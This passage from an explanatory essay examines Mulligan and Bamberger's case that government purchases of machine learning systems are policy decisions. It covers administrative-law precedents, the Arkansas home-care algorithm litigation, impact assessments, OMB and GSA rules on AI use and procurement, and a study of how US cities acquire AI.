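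The same court reached a similar result in *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987). The Food and Drug Administration had set "action levels" for unavoidable contaminants in food, such as aflatoxins, and described them as nonbinding. The court found that the precise limits bound the agency in practice. In *Hoctor v. US Department of Agriculture* (1996), a regulation required suitable fences for dangerous animals, and an internal memorandum required the fences to be eight feet high. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that when an agency "translates a general norm into a number", it is usually choosing among several ways to carry out the law. The cutoff between medium and high risk in a scoring tool is the same kind of number.

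Courts judge an agency's reasons by the standard from *State Farm*, which they have applied to technical choices much like those in machine learning. In 1990 an appeals court sent a decision about carbon monoxide monitors in mines back to the regulator, which had analyzed false negatives but ignored false positives. In 2007 another agency lost a case because it had not disclosed the method behind its model of driver fatigue and crash risk. Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that an agency that never considered such choices would plainly fail that standard.

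*Pickus*, *Community Nutrition* and *Hoctor* all concerned a failure to use notice and comment, so they do not directly establish when a software purchase needs recorded reasons. Mulligan and Bamberger use them as guides and accept that agencies can reason adequately through less formal procedures. Their test also depends on how officials behave. A score that caseworkers nearly always follow limits their discretion in practice, as the parole table did, but it is harder to argue that the scores ignored by the judges Christin studied did so. A challenger would need evidence of how often officials depart from the tool.

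### Why an explanation is not a justification

Danielle Citron warned that programmers could distort policy while translating it into code for expert systems. Mulligan and Bamberger think machine learning has changed the problem. A model trained on an agency's past decisions learns which outcomes went with which facts, but not the officials' reasons. They compare this to two students who give the same correct answer to a math problem. Unless the students show their work, nobody can assume that they used the same method, or that either method was right.

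This matters most when circumstances change. Officials can revise their judgment after new research or an election, but even a model that keeps learning is optimized for the goal its designers set. It may also perform badly on material unlike its training data. Mulligan and Bamberger cite research which found that software for labeling words as nouns, verbs and so on typically loses 10 to 20 percentage points of accuracy when it is switched from news articles to other kinds of text.

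They therefore separate explaining a model from justifying it. The Department of Agriculture gave the grocers a fairly detailed explanation. It told them which transactions looked suspicious and added that such large purchases did not fit small shops without carts or much counter space. To justify the decision, the department also needed a good reason to treat those transactions as evidence of fraud. It could have found out that it lacked one by asking how the customers shopped.

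The account of copied decisions fits a model that learns to rate disabilities from officials' earlier ratings. It fits COMPAS and PredPol less well because they predict events, although police decisions affect which events enter the data. Both kinds of system need justification, because someone had to choose the target and the threshold.

### Objections from agencies and scholars

The Internal Revenue Service told the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office that represents taxpayers within the agency, that its data analysis and predictive modeling were "internal enforcement policy" and needed no public feedback during development. In a 2010 report, the Advocate unsuccessfully recommended that policy built into software go through the same review as written instructions. The IRS has reason for concern if publishing its selection rules would help people evade them. But *Community Nutrition* shows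 that courts may disregard the label "enforcement policy". An agency could also record its reasons for a threshold without publishing the number.

The regulation scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr are more optimistic. Their 2017 article "Regulating by Robot" argues that agencies can use machine learning within existing constitutional and administrative law if they use it responsibly. In a 2019 article, they add that an agency can give adequate reasons by disclosing a system's purpose, data and tested performance, even if nobody can trace how it reached each prediction. Mulligan and Bamberger would want those disclosures too, but they object that an agency that buys a finished product often lacks the information to make them. A typical buyer may therefore be unable to use a legal defense that works for a well-informed agency.

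Administrative law also supports this case less strongly on notice and comment than on judicial review. The agencies in *Pickus* and *Community Nutrition* had claimed that their standards were policy statements, so those rulings leave the separate exemption for contracts in place. But judicial review covers only "final" action, which must complete the agency's decision-making and determine rights or have legal consequences. Signing a software contract may not qualify, so a claimant might have to wait until the agency used a score against her.

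Some agencies once gave up the exemption voluntarily. In 1969 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, recommended ending it, and in 1971 the Departments of Agriculture and Labor adopted policies to use notice and comment. Agriculture revoked its policy in 2013, and the Department of Health and Human Services withdrew a similar one in 2025. The exemption covers grants and benefits as well as contracts, so the health department can now change many rules in those areas without asking for comments, unless another law requires them. These reversals have moved federal practice away from what Mulligan and Bamberger recommend.

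Federal administrative law would not apply to most of their examples anyway. Of the main cases for the five design choices, only the food-stamp system belonged to a federal agency. People who object to state and local systems have to rely on other areas of law. Houston's teachers, for example, sued over software that rated them based on their students' test results, and in a 2017 settlement the school district agreed to stop dismissing teachers primarily because of those ratings.

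### The Arkansas ruling on home care

A dispute in Arkansas offers closer support because it depended on the state's own Administrative Procedure Act. The state's Department of Human Services had replaced nurses' assessments with an algorithm that set how many hours of home care disabled people received. The people who sued said they had lost 43 percent of their hours on average, according to *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, a summary on the legal information site Justia. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the cuts.

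In his final ruling in May 2018, the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, held that the department had violated the Act. He found that its public notice had not mentioned the new method and that a letter had told participants they would continue to receive "the same services," according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. The newspaper's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that he barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted rules allowing this. The department obtained legislators' approval for an emergency rule the same week. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that order. The chief justice dissented, writing that the department appeared to have circumvented the ruling, the newspaper reported.

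The ruling supports Mulligan and Bamberger's central claim that an agency can change public policy by changing the software that makes its decisions. It does not show that a purchase alone triggers the duty to consult, because the department had issued rules for the program but left the algorithm out of the notice. The algorithm sorted people by their diagnoses and their answers to set questions, and nothing in these accounts indicates that it had learned its rules from data. The department later adopted a new rule by the proper procedure, and the trial court lifted its ban. The state's Supreme Court then dismissed the department's appeal as moot, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

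## How agencies were meant to adopt these systems, and what has happened since

The Arkansas court could make a department consult the public about its algorithm, but consultation achieves little if neither officials nor the public understand the system. Mulligan and Bamberger address this problem in the last part of their article, where they propose shared centers of technical expertise, published impact assessments, ways for the public to try a system before an agency adopts it, and contestable design.

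### Buying a system as a policy decision

Mulligan and Bamberger proposed that a federal agency seeking a machine learning system, such as software that scores benefits claims for fraud, start by calling on a central team of specialists. They modeled the team on two offices from the Obama administration. The US Digital Service, in the Executive Office of the President, recruited engineers, designers and product managers for temporary "tours" and lent them to agencies. 18F, in the General Services Administration, helped other agencies build and repair software. Both wrote guides that any agency could use, including a joint set of web design standards. The proposed team would similarly lend people for difficult machine learning projects and write standard questions for the rest.

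Existing law suggests some of the questions an agency could ask. Federal credit rules let a lender use age in a scoring system only if the system is based on sound statistics about recent applicants and the lender revalidates it periodically. Under employment guidelines from 1978, an employer with two equally valid selection tests should use the one with less adverse impact on any race, sex or ethnic group. The benefits agency could therefore ask when the vendor last tested the fraud model, and whether an equally accurate version would flag fewer people from one group.

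The agency would record the answers in an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of the system's design choices and likely effects, made before adoption. Like an environmental impact statement, the assessment would not determine the decision, but officials would have to examine issues outside their main mission and explain their choices. Mulligan and Bamberger insist that experts take part and that the agency publish the result. Their evidence comes from the privacy assessments that a 2002 law requires for federal information systems. The Departments of Homeland Security and State both adopted radio-frequency identification chips. In Mulligan and Bamberger's account, Homeland Security did so responsibly, while State failed to discuss the technical details, the alternatives or the risks. They conclude that good assessments depend on expert staff from several disciplines. Two departments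 are limited evidence for this, but they show that the same legal duty can produce very different assessments.

Many people would still struggle to read such a document, so Mulligan and Bamberger recommend prototypes and simulations. 18F had built a prototype for a law on open spending data so that people could comment on working software. The benefits agency could put a simulation online that let visitors change the fraud threshold and see how many honest claimants would be investigated. Before signing, the agency would need to secure the right to test the software, because vendors' contracts can restrict testing.

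Contestable design continues the process after the purchase. HunchLab, a program that forecasts crime, lets communities decide how serious each type of crime is compared with others and adjust for how well patrols deter it, since police on the street do less to prevent crimes indoors.

An invented example shows how the weights can change where patrols go. The software predicts 10 burglaries and 0.1 murders a month in one district, and 4 burglaries and 0.3 murders in another. If a murder counts as 20 burglaries, the first district scores 12 and the second 10, so the first gets the extra patrols. If a murder counts as 50 burglaries, the same forecasts give scores of 15 and 19, and the patrols go to the second district.

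Mulligan and Bamberger also want designs that keep staff alert. A system can occasionally hand an automated task back to a person, which has reduced complacency in experiments, or it can show a confidence level for each result. They want the software to leave the choice of definition for disputed values, such as fairness, open to revision.

This flexibility can conflict with the rest of the process. If an agency publishes its reasons for a threshold of 75 and a supervisor lowers it to 60 the following week, the published reasons no longer describe the policy. The agency would have to decide who may change which settings, and record each change. HunchLab's weights raise the same problem, because a police commander could set them without asking anyone in the community.

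### Organ allocation, Pennsylvania and New York City

The most complete precedent is the national network that allocates donated organs, which Congress established in 1984. Specialist committees gather evidence and debate the rules for each organ, and can test a proposed kidney formula in a simulation. The network publishes the factors and their weights. Under the regulations that Mulligan and Bamberger describe, it had to send proposed policies to the Secretary of Health and Human Services sixty days before they took effect. The Secretary had to publish the significant ones, and nobody could enforce those without the Secretary's approval. However, an explicit formula is much easier to publish and debate than a learned model, and people recognized from the start that allocating organs was a political as well as a medical question.

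Pennsylvania applied a similar approach to criminal sentencing. A 2010 law directed the state's sentencing commission to create a tool to estimate the risk of reoffending. The commission did its own research, held workshops with academics and commissioned an outside study. In April 2018 it gave the Urban Institute, a research organization, a complete set of files for an independent review. That September, eight years after the law, it published responses to public comments.

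New York City set up a task force to recommend how the city should review automated decision systems across all its agencies. In April 2019 two members, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, testified that the city had "not identified even a single system" to them. The task force had begun developing "ADS Cards" to collect specific details about a system from its developers and operators, but the two said the city had forced it to abandon the project.

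Mulligan and Bamberger suggest that agencies may have found such a broad inquiry more threatening, or less useful, than one confined to a single field. The same problem could affect their own proposal, since a central team for the whole federal government would have just as broad a scope. Agencies came to 18F for help with their projects, which gave it an advantage over the task force, but they might be less welcoming to a team that also questioned their policy choices.

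### What happened to the expert offices

GSA closed 18F in March 2025, after nearly eleven years. Thomas Shedd, a senior GSA official, told staff by email that the administration had identified the office as "non-critical" (Federal News Network, *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office*, 2025). A GSA spokesperson confirmed the terminations to FedScoop. President Trump had already renamed the US Digital Service as the US DOGE Service in an executive order of January 20, 2025, and changed its purpose to modernizing federal technology to improve efficiency.

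The government still has central technology staff in the Technology Transformation Services, 18F's parent office. The federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, became its acting director in February 2026, according to GSA's *Greg Barbaccia Appointed Acting Director of the Technology Transformation Services*. Shedd's email presented the closure of 18F as part of a wider cut to "non-essential consulting", so it gives little evidence of whether shared expertise had worked.

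### Federal rules on using AI

Impact assessments have fared better. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued binding rules for federal agencies in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), after taking public comments on a draft and publishing a response. Agencies had to assess AI that affected people's rights or safety. According to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*, they also had to consult affected communities and the public, and stop using a system for decisions if they could not mitigate the risk of discrimination. The ACLU (2025) valued two other provisions: plain-language public inventories and notice to people harmed by a decision.

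OMB also asked for public comments on purchasing in its *Request for Information* (2024) and issued a separate purchasing memo that September. OMB replaced both memos on April 3, 2025, according to the Department of Energy's (2026) purchasing guidance. In the White House (2025) announcement, Barbaccia blamed the slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes."

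Despite that criticism, much of the earlier policy survived. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) compare the 2024 and 2025 memos on AI use. The new memo gives less priority to bias and equity, and it drops the presumption that many education systems, and those protecting elections, need the stricter safeguards. But agencies must still publish inventories, and they must stop using "high-impact" AI that doesn't meet minimum practices. These include testing before deployment and an impact assessment, according to ML Strategies. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo, so she has some stake in its legacy, but she and Selbst support the comparison with specific provisions. Both memos also cover very simple models, so using logistic regression to produce a risk score does not exempt an agency from the rules.

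An impact assessment is the closest thing in these rules to the recorded reasons that Mulligan and Bamberger want. But the memos inform the public mainly through the inventories, whose entries are no substitute for published assessments. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors could also have trouble telling when in a purchase to do the assessment. If it comes after the contract is signed, the agency may have to pay extra to fix any problems it finds.

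The stricter safeguards apply only to systems that count as high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel agency told other agencies in August that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably does not count. An agency that accepts this view can use such a tool without those safeguards. The classification also affects disclosure, since OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report every high-impact use individually.

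Mulligan was working in the White House when the 2024 memo appeared. She had joined as deputy US chief technology officer for policy, according to FedScoop's *Deirdre Mulligan appointed White House deputy chief technology officer for policy*. A transcript of her February 2024 speech, *Keynote With The White House's Deirdre Mulligan*, places her in the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Her job there does not show that she or her article influenced the memo. Friedler and Selbst trace the memo to a decade of work by advocates, academics and industry, and to the same office's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

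### Federal rules on contract terms

More recent federal rules deal mainly with what vendors must promise. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to write these principles into new contracts. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency may ask for more, such as bias test results, but it does not have to publish what it receives or invite comments on it. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

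Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts. The Department of Energy issued guidance on the memo in May 2026. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon followed in October with a memo to its purchasing officials.

GSA has written a standard AI clause for its own contracts. It published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), through a comment process for its supplier schedules instead of traditional notice and comment, according to JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). After a second round of comments, GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its regulations that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. The clause took effect on October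 19, 2026.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA revised its terms to remove most references to "unbiased AI principles" and now asks vendors for "reasonable efforts" to make their models answer factually. Vendors must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias or weakens safeguards, and the government may run its own tests and suspend a model at any time. The revisions show that an agency can consult on purchasing terms and change them in response. But people were commenting on general terms for AI contracts, and had no say in whether a particular agency should score benefit claims or where it should set the threshold.

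| Federal rule | Assessment or documents | Publication | Public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 memo on AI use (replaced) | Agency assesses AI that affects rights or safety | Inventory of uses | On the draft memo and on agencies' uses |
| 2025 memo on AI use | Agency assesses high-impact AI | Inventory of uses | Agencies seek feedback on uses where appropriate |
| December 2025 memo on language models | Vendor gives documents to the agency | Not required | Not required |
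| GSA clause, October 2026 | Vendor reports harmful changes | The clause itself | Two rounds on drafts, with another promised before a formal rule |

### Whether purchasing can do the work of regulation

Some scholars think purchasing could be the main way to regulate government AI. David Rubenstein, a law professor, argued in "Acquiring Ethical AI" (2021) that agencies should assess risks before they buy and make vendors compete on ethics as well as price. *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, also calls procurement a potential "critical regulatory lever" and criticizes rules that had long favored the lowest qualifying bidder. The approach has the advantage of using contracts that agencies already sign and vendors want to win.

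Mulligan and Bamberger also want better contracts, but as part of a policymaking process. A contract can require a vendor to disclose its error rates without requiring the agency to tell the public which errors it prefers. Through the language-model memo, the government could demand changes from vendors without a new statute, but it also put a disputed value, neutrality, into the contracts without requiring agencies to consult the public.

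Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, looked at how such purchases happen in practice. Between December 2023 and June 2024 they interviewed 19 employees who helped oversee technology purchases in seven US cities. Five of the cities could not develop AI themselves. A large purchase typically began with a solicitation, in which the city described what it wanted and scored the vendors' proposals. But employees could often avoid this step by using a free tool, paying for a cheap one with a city purchasing card, or joining a contract that another government had negotiated. Vendors also added AI features to software that cities already used. Cities received some systems as gifts, such as the predictive policing technology that the company Palantir donated to New Orleans.

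Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI outside formal solicitations. Nineteen interviews cannot establish that proportion, especially since the researchers found participants through personal contacts and the sample leaned toward large cities. The interviews do show that cities acquire some AI outside that process and that officials may not notice when this happens. An IT director in one large city said his department had little control over smaller purchases and often could not see them. Another city sent everything involving a vendor, including donations, through a central review.

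Staff often did not know what to ask or how to judge the answers. One city bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor. A privacy manager asked vendors for a model's R-squared, a measure of how well it fits the data, but did not know what value would be acceptable. Vendors often refused to provide basic information, such as accuracy for different demographic groups, saying it was proprietary. Rebecca, a data officer identified by a pseudonym, rejected a product for this reason; her city required purchases to pass an AI review. In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead anyway.

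These findings count against relying on contract terms alone. Terms in a solicitation don't apply to tools acquired without one, and a single city has little bargaining power with a vendor whose software it already depends on. Mulligan and Bamberger's process would also miss tools acquired without a solicitation if it begins with procurement. The federal memos on AI use partly avoid this problem by covering AI that agencies develop or use as well as AI they buy. Three of the seven cities had set up AI reviews outside the formal purchasing process, and these reviews could also cover free tools. A tool's price is a poor guide to whether it needs review, since a donated policing system can affect the public far more than an expensive payroll program.

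### Cost and delay

A policymaking process takes time and money, as Pennsylvania's eight years suggest. An agency with a backlog of claims may reasonably worry that people will wait longer for help while officials write assessments. Mulligan and Bamberger accept that separate efforts by individual agencies are "costly, and time-consuming," but argue that shared experts and standard guidance would spread the burden. They would also exempt purchases that make no policy.

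How much time agencies save depends on how much of the work they can share. Suppose 50 agencies buy a product that takes 300 hours to assess. Separate assessments would take 15,000 hours. If 260 of the 300 hours went into questions common to every buyer, such as how the vendor trained the model, the agencies could do that part once and the total would fall to 2,260 hours. Each agency would still have to check the system on its own population and choose its own threshold. Wisconsin, for example, would still have needed to validate COMPAS locally even if it had borrowed another state's study.

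With 18F gone, some of this sharing now happens between local governments. The Government AI Coalition, which formed while Johnson and colleagues were doing their interviews, offers model contract terms and a standard fact sheet for vendors to complete. Several of the cities had adopted parts of these. A small city can get good questions this way at almost no cost, but it still needs someone who can judge the answers and has the authority to refuse the purchase.
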